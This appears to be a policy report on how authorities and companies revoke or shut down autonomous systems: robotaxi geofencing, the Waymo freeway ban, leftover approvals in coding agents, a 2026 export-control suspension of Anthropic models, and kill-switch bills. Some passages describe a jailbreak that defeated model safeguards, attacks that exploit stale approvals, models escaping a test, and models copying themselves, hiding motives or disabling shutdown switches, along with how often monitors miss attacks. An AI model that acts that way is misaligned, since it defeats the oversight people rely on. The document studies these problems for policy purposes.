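The official sends the message to the manufacturer, not to the cars, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The two-minute limit applies only to giving that instruction, so cars may still be in the area when it expires. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so one that was well outside the zone when the official sent the message could enter it before the manufacturer's deadline. A car already inside still has to find a way out. The revocation delay therefore includes the time the official takes to send the message, up to two minutes for the manufacturer to give the instruction, and the time the cars take to obey.

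The DMV has loosened its requirements since it first drafted the regulations. Under the draft (California DMV, 2025), cars could not operate in the zone until the agency that had sent the message allowed travel to resume. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed. The final definition requires a manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for a period that the official specifies and can extend.

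Under the draft, a street could have stayed closed to driverless cars long after the firefighters had left if everyone forgot about the zone. The restriction now lapses by itself under the final rule, but an official who is busy with a fire has to remember to extend it. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced the regulations on 28 April, cars inside a zone must exit, no more may enter, and violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. The adopted text supports a narrower reading, in which the company's firm duty is to issue the direction on time.

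Officials who want to start sending messages also have to notify the manufacturer in advance, because it has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A fire department that first gives notice during a fire may not receive the information in time.

The law also gives officials a way to stop or move individual cars. The manufacturer must run a free emergency phone line whenever its cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the cars' situation and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Most driverless cars must also carry a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to such a person within 30 seconds. Heavy commercial vehicles are exempt from the voice device, but not from the phone line or the geofencing duty.

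The power to move a stopped robotaxi is of little use if dispatchers can't quickly reach the person who has it, as a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed. Cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive.

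The emergency message does well on two of the three tests, since the official at the scene can usually see the emergency, and choosing an area and a duration allows for precision. It is weaker on authentication, because the statute does not specify how a manufacturer should confirm that a message came from an official. The DMV's rules require manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. But if an impostor deceives the company's staff, the cars will receive a genuine command based on a false message. Companies and officials could use the 30-day preparation period to agree on a way to verify messages.

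Little public evidence so far shows how the system works in an emergency. Officials do not appear to have publicised any use of it between July and early December 2026. Three days after the law took effect, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks and blocked parking for hours, according to KQED. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that several ran out of battery. Neither account mentions a geofencing message, and it is not clear that one would have helped, because a car stuck in traffic with a flat battery cannot leave.

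A later rule concerns the result rather than the instruction. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the state will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. This gives companies a reason to make sure their cars actually move, but the rule still allows a car to block a fire crew for half an hour without a penalty, which is a long delay during a fire.

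### How Waymo lost access to freeways

When a manufacturer receives an emergency message, all of its driverless cars lose permission to enter an area. The DMV can also withdraw permissions from one company because of how its cars have performed.

Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit, and it rarely did. In August 2023, Cruise robotaxis blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV did not want to take Cruise off the road entirely, so it worked with the company on a voluntary 50% cut to its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash, and Cruise never got its driverless permit back. A regulator that can only withdraw a whole permit may wait too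 long to act or have to rely on the company's goodwill.

The new regulations let the California DMV impose narrower restrictions. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, limit the places, road types, weather or hours in which they operate, or require a person on board. The DMV's announcement also mentions speed, which is not in the regulation's list, though that list is open-ended. If the DMV finds an "imminent hazard", it can impose a restriction immediately, and a company's request for a hearing does not put the order on hold.

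The DMV used this approach against Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier and paused them in May 2026, after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into closed construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 such incidents and a recall of 4,000 vehicles. Waymo began returning to freeways on 29 July, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

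On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. A DMV spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars continued to drive on ordinary streets.

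The restriction covered every freeway, although the main problem was roadworks. The DMV could in principle have barred Waymo only from construction zones, but the cars were already supposed to stay out of closed ones, and the incidents suggested that they could not always recognise them. A permission that depends on the agent noticing a condition gives little protection if the problem is that the agent fails to notice it. A freeway ban avoids this problem because maps show which roads are freeways.

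So the DMV chose a less precise boundary that the cars could reliably observe. As a result, Waymo also lost all its driving on stretches of freeway without roadworks, and its passengers have slower journeys. That seems reasonable for a short suspension. It would be harder to justify over several years, because the order would keep the cars off safe roads as well as dangerous ones.

The trigger was also a judgement by officials, unlike a geofence, which automatically ends a car's permission when it crosses a line. Officials looked at a pattern that went back at least to May and concluded that earlier measures had not worked. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the construction incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The order came six days after that incident.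 A judgement of this kind takes time, whereas an official who closes a street because of a fire can see the reason immediately.

The two restrictions also end differently. An emergency zone expires after its stated duration, but the freeway ban has no end date and cannot be lifted until Waymo produces enough evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, although California's order did not apply there. A regulator's withdrawal of permission can therefore affect operations outside its jurisdiction if the operator accepts that the same fault exists everywhere.

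### When a software agent's situation changes

A car's position is a pair of coordinates, so a short calculation determines which side of a boundary it is on. A software agent, however, may move from a safe situation to a dangerous one without any comparable change in what the enforcement point can measure.

A coding agent writes and runs software on its user's computer. The user might approve a command that runs a project's tests. A month later, the agent might issue the same command while working on a project that the user downloaded from a stranger. The command would then run whatever the stranger put in the test files. The command's text, the user and the computer's location would all be the same, but the reason for the approval would no longer hold.

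Coding agents often remember approvals because users dislike answering the same question many times a day. An agent that runs on a schedule with no user present needs some lasting permission to work. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight production coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, store approvals. They found that approvals could persist across tasks and sessions, so the agents later acted without asking for approval they would otherwise have needed. They call this remaining permission "residual authority".

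Four of the agents, Codex, Gemini CLI, Goose and OpenCode, saved approvals as rules that allowed later actions. One agent's rules matched only the name of a tool, which covers many possible actions, while another's matched the exact command. Matching the exact command is safer, but it doesn't solve the problem of the stranger's project, where the command is the same but its surroundings have changed. None of these rules records why the user approved the action.

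Zhang and colleagues then tested whether leftover approvals make attacks more likely to succeed. They compared agents without earlier approvals to agents that had accumulated some through ordinary, harmless tasks. In 508 cases from a standard benchmark, run with models from six families, leftover approvals raised the attackers' success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points. In 55 live cases with Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, the average increase was 24.9 points.

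These numbers come from attacks built to exploit old approvals, so they don't measure how often users are harmed in daily work. The 35.1 points are the worst result, not a typical one. An agent without earlier approvals is only as safe as the person answering its questions, who may click "yes" out of habit. But in each case the user had really given the approval, and the permission remained after its context had gone. The software had applied its rules as intended, and there was no stolen password or invalid signature to alert a security system.

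A system can revoke an approval when it detects observable signs that the context has changed, such as a new project folder, altered files, a different login or the end of a task. Some of these signs are fairly precise. The end of a task seems the most natural, and Zhang and colleagues point to other research on withdrawing temporary permissions when the work that justified them ends. But a long-running agent's tasks may not have clear endings. If the manager asks the purchasing agent to keep the storerooms full, the task could last for years.

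This problem was easier for Shajari's trading agent because its owners had tied its authority to market conditions they could measure. But they had to decide beforehand which measurements mattered, so a danger that nobody had thought to measure would not have changed the agent's authority.

Purpose is the hardest kind of context to measure. Suppose the hospital plans a new ward and the manager approves six patient monitors at $6,000 each, to be ordered over the coming months. The board then cancels the ward. The fourth order is within the agent's $10,000 limit, from an approved supplier, and at the right price. Nothing the payment system checks has changed, and the agent never saw the minutes of the board meeting.

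The hospital could prevent this by writing the purpose into the permission in a form that a computer can check. For example, it could attach the approval to a project code for the ward and have the payment system reject any order whose code has been closed. When the board cancels the ward, the finance office closes the code, and the fourth order fails. This makes a change of purpose about as easy to detect as a car crossing a boundary, provided that staff create the code when the manager approves the monitors and remember to close it when the ward is cancelled.

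## Government orders to restrict or shut down AI systems

A government can order a company to withdraw an entire AI model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order with this effect under export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the United States had never before used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market.

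### How an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable, the public version, had safeguards to block dangerous uses of that skill. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations doing defensive security work could use it.

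Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompting, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied both inside and outside the United States, and included foreign nationals among Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models stayed available.

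The order required a partial revocation based on users' nationality, but no enforcement point could carry it out. A model provider can usually block an account because it knows which account sent each request, but it can't block users by nationality if it has never recorded that information.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The department did not publish its letter, and Anthropic said it gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Fortune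 (2026) reports that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for the order. Only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, and the company itself had said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks, which bypass such safeguards, was probably impossible. Officials who heard of a jailbreak within three days of the release could not be sure whether it was a small gap or the first sign of a large one. Customers could get their access back, but nobody could have undone the damage if a foreign intelligence service had used the model to break into a network over the weekend.

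Anthropic objected on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. It supported a government power to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts, but said this order did not meet those criteria.

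Anthropic later tested its claim about other models and found that three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If this is right, the order did little to hinder attackers, who could have used a different model.

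Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, and most of the public detail comes from the company. But others can repeat the comparison, since most of the models are publicly available. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Officials may have been right to worry on 12 June, but this suggests they could have learned more before acting. Anthropic's statement that evening already included an early version of the comparison, and a day's delay might have given the government's own testers enough time to check it.

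### How access returned and what customers lost

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

Mythos came back before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards. Mythos had a short list of known users, so the government could approve organisations by name. Fable was open to the public, so there was no such list.

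The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Mythos was available to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its other partners.

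In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, and Fable then passes them to an older model. When customers regained access, the product was therefore slightly more restricted than before.

The Next Web describes the shutdown's effect on one customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It told a federal court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not catch up after a suspension in such a fast-moving field. The order was intended to improve security, but it also interrupted safety research by the British government's AI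 Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

Legion's complaint was probably written to make the harm sound as serious as possible, and customers could still use Anthropic's older models. But how easily a customer can switch depends on how its software works. A person who chats with a model can pick another from a menu, while a company that has tested an agent on one model may have to test it again on the next or risk missing errors.

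Legion filed its suit on 23 June and dropped it after access returned, so no court ruled in that case on whether the order was lawful. Legion's lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The department's legal authority for the order is open to question. Mayer Brown identifies two new steps in the government's reasoning. The department treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.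 Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked this power.

*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) adds that the department has often used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. However, the department had never used one to stop every foreign national in the world from using a product.

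### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Six weeks after the order, members of Congress proposed a power specifically for restricting or shutting down AI systems, although their immediate reason was OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion. Their bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and the Secretary of Homeland Security would use the power through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency.

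The bill covers only companies whose AI system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an online service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would update these definitions every year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

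A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

Anthropic would have needed the third ability in June, but it would have helped only if the company had known its users' nationalities.

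The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures when there is evidence of a credible risk. These include slowing the model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The hospital's purchasing agent, for example, might keep running on last year's model. But the bill requires the Secretary only to consider these measures, so the final rules might leave them out.

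The emergency power has a different threshold. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A credible risk of an incident would not be enough. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
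- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The second kind requires a disaster to have happened, but the other three don't require any damage. If a company caught its model hiding an action from a monitor, the government could order a shutdown even if the action was harmless. Read literally, the fourth kind could cover fairly ordinary malfunctions, since software often does things nobody intended. The requirement that something has "occurred" is therefore hard to meet when a government fears misuse by people, but surprisingly easy to meet when it is worried about a model's own behaviour.

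All four apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to others. The bill might therefore not cover the event that prompted it. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being red-teaming once the models escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". Amazon's jailbreak would probably not count either, since researchers found it and no attack followed.

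Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must take the action it specifies. The bill says this action should be proportionate to the incident, and it can range from suspending one account to a full shutdown. The company must also preserve the model's weights and records, tell operators and users as far as practicable how the order might affect them, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance itself, for example through an audit or inspection. That check matters because a company can mistakenly report that it has shut off a model while a server is still running it, much as a receiver can acknowledge a notice that never reaches its gateways.

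A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, who issued the order, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and failure to respond counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court and does not specify when an order expires.

Fines reach $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue test takes in about $1.4 million a day from its system ($500 million ÷ 365), so the higher fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the system. But a company with more than $7.3 billion in annual revenue from a system would take in more each day than it could lose in fines. For the largest developers, the more serious threat might be a court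 order, which the bill also allows the Attorney General to obtain.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July as H.R. 9917. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats have since elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post in the House. He wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends in early January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

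### Other proposals, in America and abroad

The main alternative in the Senate is the AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require a shutdown mechanism in advanced models sold in the United States. Kennedy said that developers, rather than the federal government, would decide when to use it (Mark, 2026, *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill*). In September, he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. Paul wanted a better understanding of AI regulation first, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* (Bolt, 2026), a column that takes his side.

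Paul's objection is weaker against a bill that only requires a shutdown mechanism than against one that lets officials use it. Congress can decide that a shutdown should be possible without knowing exactly when one would be justified.

California is also considering requirements for AI developers, separately from its geofencing law for driverless cars. Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September, and five days later he named four experts to advise on the recommendations it calls for. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists two of the proposals then under consideration, which would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most advanced models and place independent assessors inside the companies to verify their safety frameworks and evaluations. The assessors could make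 the shutoff more useful, because they may notice a problem weeks before an official would.

Federal law could limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. A revised outline from one of its sponsors, published on 19 November, would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal standard.

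In May, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Computer Weekly reports that the amendment would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. The founder of ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter controls, argued that Britain could not be truly sovereign over AI without being able to shut down a model that threatened its security.

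A data centre may run hospital records and payroll systems alongside an AI model, so using this power to turn it off would affect many people who have nothing to do with the emergency. A British order also could not switch off a model that British customers use over the internet if it runs on computers in another country. Foreign governments can cut off British users too, as the June order from Washington did to British government researchers, although the British government had made no such decision.

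Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit, to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, the people overseeing it must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market, must meet these design requirements. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign competent people to oversee it.

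Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the stop button to someone who works with the system, not to a regulator. Other parts of the Act let authorities order a dangerous product off the market, but that process is slower. An AI agent that orders gloves and syringes for a hospital would probably not count as high-risk, because that use is not on the Act's list.

The measures differ most in who makes the decision:

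| Measure | Who decides to stop the system | What has to happen first | What the decision can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Officials judge that foreign access is a security risk | Foreign nationals' use of two models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Anything from one account to a whole system |
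| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer judges it necessary | An advanced model |
| Sobel's amendment | British government | A dire emergency | Data centres and AI models |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | The person overseeing the system | That person judges it necessary | One high-risk system |

### Should a government hold the switch?

The argument for giving this power to a government rests on four premises:

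1. Developers may fail to stop a dangerous system in time.
2. Officials can recognise an emergency when it happens.
3. Companies can carry out an order narrowly enough that it does more good than harm.
4. Other institutions can prevent or correct abuse of the power.

If the first premise is false, the switch is unnecessary. If any of the others is false, the switch may still be worth having for extreme cases, but using it becomes much more dangerous.

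#### Would developers stop in time?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point out that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut those models down. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) that such models should never be deployed "without a reliable off switch". Developers also have a reason to hesitate before shutting down a model in use, because they lose revenue as soon as they turn it off, while most of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people.

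Companies may want the ability to shut down their agents anyway. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, says he expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to release products faster and win customers from those who can't. But a company that can shut down its models may still choose not to. In June, Anthropic disabled both models within hours when ordered to, but would not have done so otherwise because it considered the jailbreak minor.

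If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, as its evidence suggests, this is a poor example of a developer failing to act. The incidents disclosed between July and September support the premise better, since Anthropic took months to notice the earliest of its own incidents. However, a government that relies on companies for its information would not have noticed it either.

A shutdown switch may also fail for technical reasons, whoever controls it. Semafor notes that capable models may try to avoid being turned off by copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models attempting all three. Building the switch outside the model and testing it regularly, which the bill's audits would encourage, could reduce this risk. The risk is harder to address when a copy has already left the company's computers or when anyone can download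 the model's weights, because the developer has no control over a copy on someone else's machine.

#### Would officials recognise an emergency?

Officials can easily confirm that some of the incidents covered by the AI Kill Switch Act have occurred. They would notice ten deaths, for example, although it may take months to establish that an AI system caused them. Other incidents leave no trace outside the company. If a model hides an action from its monitors, the developer's staff would probably find out first. The bill then gives them 15 days to report it, which is a long time if the agent can do serious damage in an afternoon.

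The June order is the best available test of officials' judgement, and the result is not encouraging. The reported jailbreak was real, but officials seem to have misjudged its importance because they did not establish what other models could do. A program that flags stolen logins without accounting for how rare they are has a similar problem.

If the government can always justify an order to restrict or shut down an AI system by appealing to evidence it won't disclose, outsiders can't tell a well-founded order from a mistaken one. Defenders of this power could answer that secret intelligence may explain why officials acted on something that looked minor to everyone else, and in some future case such intelligence may be decisive.

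A better answer is that recognition can improve. After the controls ended, Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

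By Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale would not settle every dispute, and companies that help write it may prefer a high threshold. But it would give officials a standard to apply before they send a letter, and outsiders a way to judge the decision afterwards.

#### Could a company carry out an order narrowly?

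The June order named foreign nationals, but it cut off hundreds of millions of people because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. A company could have kept some of them connected if, before the emergency, it had recorded its users' countries or verified the organisations they worked for. The exemption for Mythos worked because Anthropic already knew who the Mythos users were.

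Limiting an order to certain users has drawbacks. To block foreign nationals, a company would have to collect proof of nationality from everyone, and many users would object to giving an AI company a copy of their passport. Collecting this information would also make it easier for a government to single out groups of people for reasons unrelated to safety. Blocking a capability is less intrusive. If officials fear cyberattacks, a company can block requests for help with them from all users, which is roughly what Anthropic's new classifier did.

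Frazier asks what a kill switch would shut off. A model's developer may be unable to answer, because it knows which accounts use the model but may not know what they use it for, such as running a hospital's purchasing or writing advertisements. The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this problem. It requires the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and companies to warn users where practicable. But a hospital would have no time to prepare a backup if the warning arrived as the model was shut off.

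A full shutdown could be the cautious choice, despite the damage, if a model were copying itself from one company's network to the next. Nobody would know which accounts were safe to leave on, and a narrow order might miss some of the copies. This supports having both options and reserving full shutdowns for emergencies in which a narrow order would fail.

#### Could anyone prevent abuse?

A government that can shut down a company's product can use that power to punish the company. Just Security notes that nobody outside the government knew why it had restricted Anthropic's models but not those of competitors. Some observers suspected a link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, but no public evidence confirms that link. A secret order leaves such suspicions unresolved even if officials acted in good faith. Just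 Security recommends that the department publish guidance on the threat and on what a company must do to resolve it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be an improvement in this respect. It lists the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress on each one, and provides for court review. However, the official who issued the order also hears the first appeal, and information that companies submit is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

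Lieu and Moran had a good reason not to let an appeal pause an order, since otherwise a company could keep a dangerous system running just by filing a petition. But an order can do most of its damage before a court rules. Legion's case ended within weeks because access had returned, and any challenge to a short shutdown could end the same way. A government could then use the power repeatedly without a judge ever deciding whether it was lawful.

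Courts have even less power over what companies agree to informally. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, computing power for official testing and advance copies of its threat reports. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, and much of it may be good policy. The day Mythos was partially exempted, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. No public order required this. Companies may comply with a mere request once a government has shown that it can take a product offline in an evening.

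If an emergency order expired after, say, two weeks unless a judge renewed it, officials could still act within the hour but would soon have to show their evidence to someone independent. California's emergency zones for driverless cars already work similarly. As with those zones, an order could expire while the danger continues, but this is less likely if a court can renew it within a day.

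## Companies and infrastructure that can cut an agent off

A government order to stop an AI system works only if some company can carry it out, and companies can also cut off an agent without an order. The hospital's purchasing agent runs on rented computers, uses another company's model, signs in through a login service, pays through a payment firm and shops on suppliers' websites. Each of these companies could stop some or all of the agent's work, although most never agreed to supervise it.

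### What each company can see and stop

Feldgoise and colleagues sort shutdown mechanisms by level, from the hardware an AI system needs up to the software and communication links through which it acts. Each level has narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and whoever runs the hardware can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The same approach works for the companies that the purchasing agent depends on:

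| Layer | What the company can see | Narrowest cut | Who suffers from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Which machines are running, and how hard | One chip or server | Everyone whose software shares the machine |
| Cloud host | Which customer rents which virtual machine | One virtual machine | The customer's other programs on that machine |
| Model provider | The agent's instructions, the model's replies and its requests for tools | One request or one capability | The operator and anyone relying on the agent |
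| Identity provider | Which services the agent signs in to, and when | One agent's access to one service | The operator, and its staff if they share the login |
| Network operator | Addresses, times and volumes, but rarely encrypted content | One address | Everyone behind that address, perhaps a whole hospital |
| Payment firm | Payer, payee and amount | One payment or card | The buyer and the unpaid supplier |
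| Website | What a visitor does on its pages | One account, or one function such as checkout | The user, who may also lose the account for personal use |

A data centre can stop an agent completely, but its staff can't tell whether a busy machine is ordering gloves or attacking a bank. A payment firm can see that the agent is sending $6,000 to a supplier it has never used, but blocking the payment doesn't stop the agent from doing anything else.

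The model provider is unusually well placed to cut an agent off because it can both read what the agent is trying to do and stop it from making further decisions, but it has to notice the problem first. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the reasoning that models write down as they work and alerts staff to anything dangerous. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that after an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes two actions a second could take 3,600 in that time.

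Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with 40 simulated attacks designed for the test. The monitor missed 20 of them in all ten trials, and there were only eight that it caught every time.

Whoever orders a shutdown has to work out where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who can do that and how to reach them. Feldgoise and colleagues add that someone then has to verify that the shutdown worked. If a person is misusing a commercial model, the provider can close their account. If an agent has escaped from its developer's computers without the developer noticing, several companies may have to act together. For example, if it has copied itself to machines at three cloud hosts, shutting it down at one leaves the copies at the other two running.

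In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to run. If the licence lapsed, any agent running on the chip would stop, whatever model it used. So would every other program on the chip, because the chip can't distinguish between programs. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to make them much harder to tamper with, and the countries that have such chips would need to coordinate.

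### Models that anyone can download

A model provider cannot cut off an agent that runs on an openly downloadable model, because users run their own copies and the provider never sees their requests. If users run the model on suitable computers of their own, a cloud host cannot cut the agent off either.

An agent that does business with the outside world needs other people's cooperation, even if it runs on a downloaded model. If the hospital replaced its commercial model with a downloaded one, the model's developer could no longer cut the agent off, but the payment firm could still suspend its payments, suppliers could close its accounts, and the identity provider could refuse to renew its login.

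Some agents need little cooperation from outside companies. An agent that runs on its owner's computer and searches software for weaknesses doesn't need a payment card or a supplier's website. Once the owner has downloaded the model, only someone who controls that computer can stop the agent. A thief's agent may also use stolen logins, which will work until their real owners notice.

Whether a developer can cut off an agent depends partly on where the model runs, and also on whether the public can download it. A customer may run a commercial model on systems that the developer cannot reach, which became an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

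### Products that cut agents off

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a feature called AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. It lets a customer's security team block an agent's access to AI models at a gateway, the software that passes the agent's requests to a model. The model provider continues to serve everyone else.

According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development*, CrowdStrike's kill switch does not yet cover employees' computers, cloud systems, identities, online business applications or browsers. The company is still developing controls for these. It also plans to add a way to terminate agents on the computers where they run, but has given no date.

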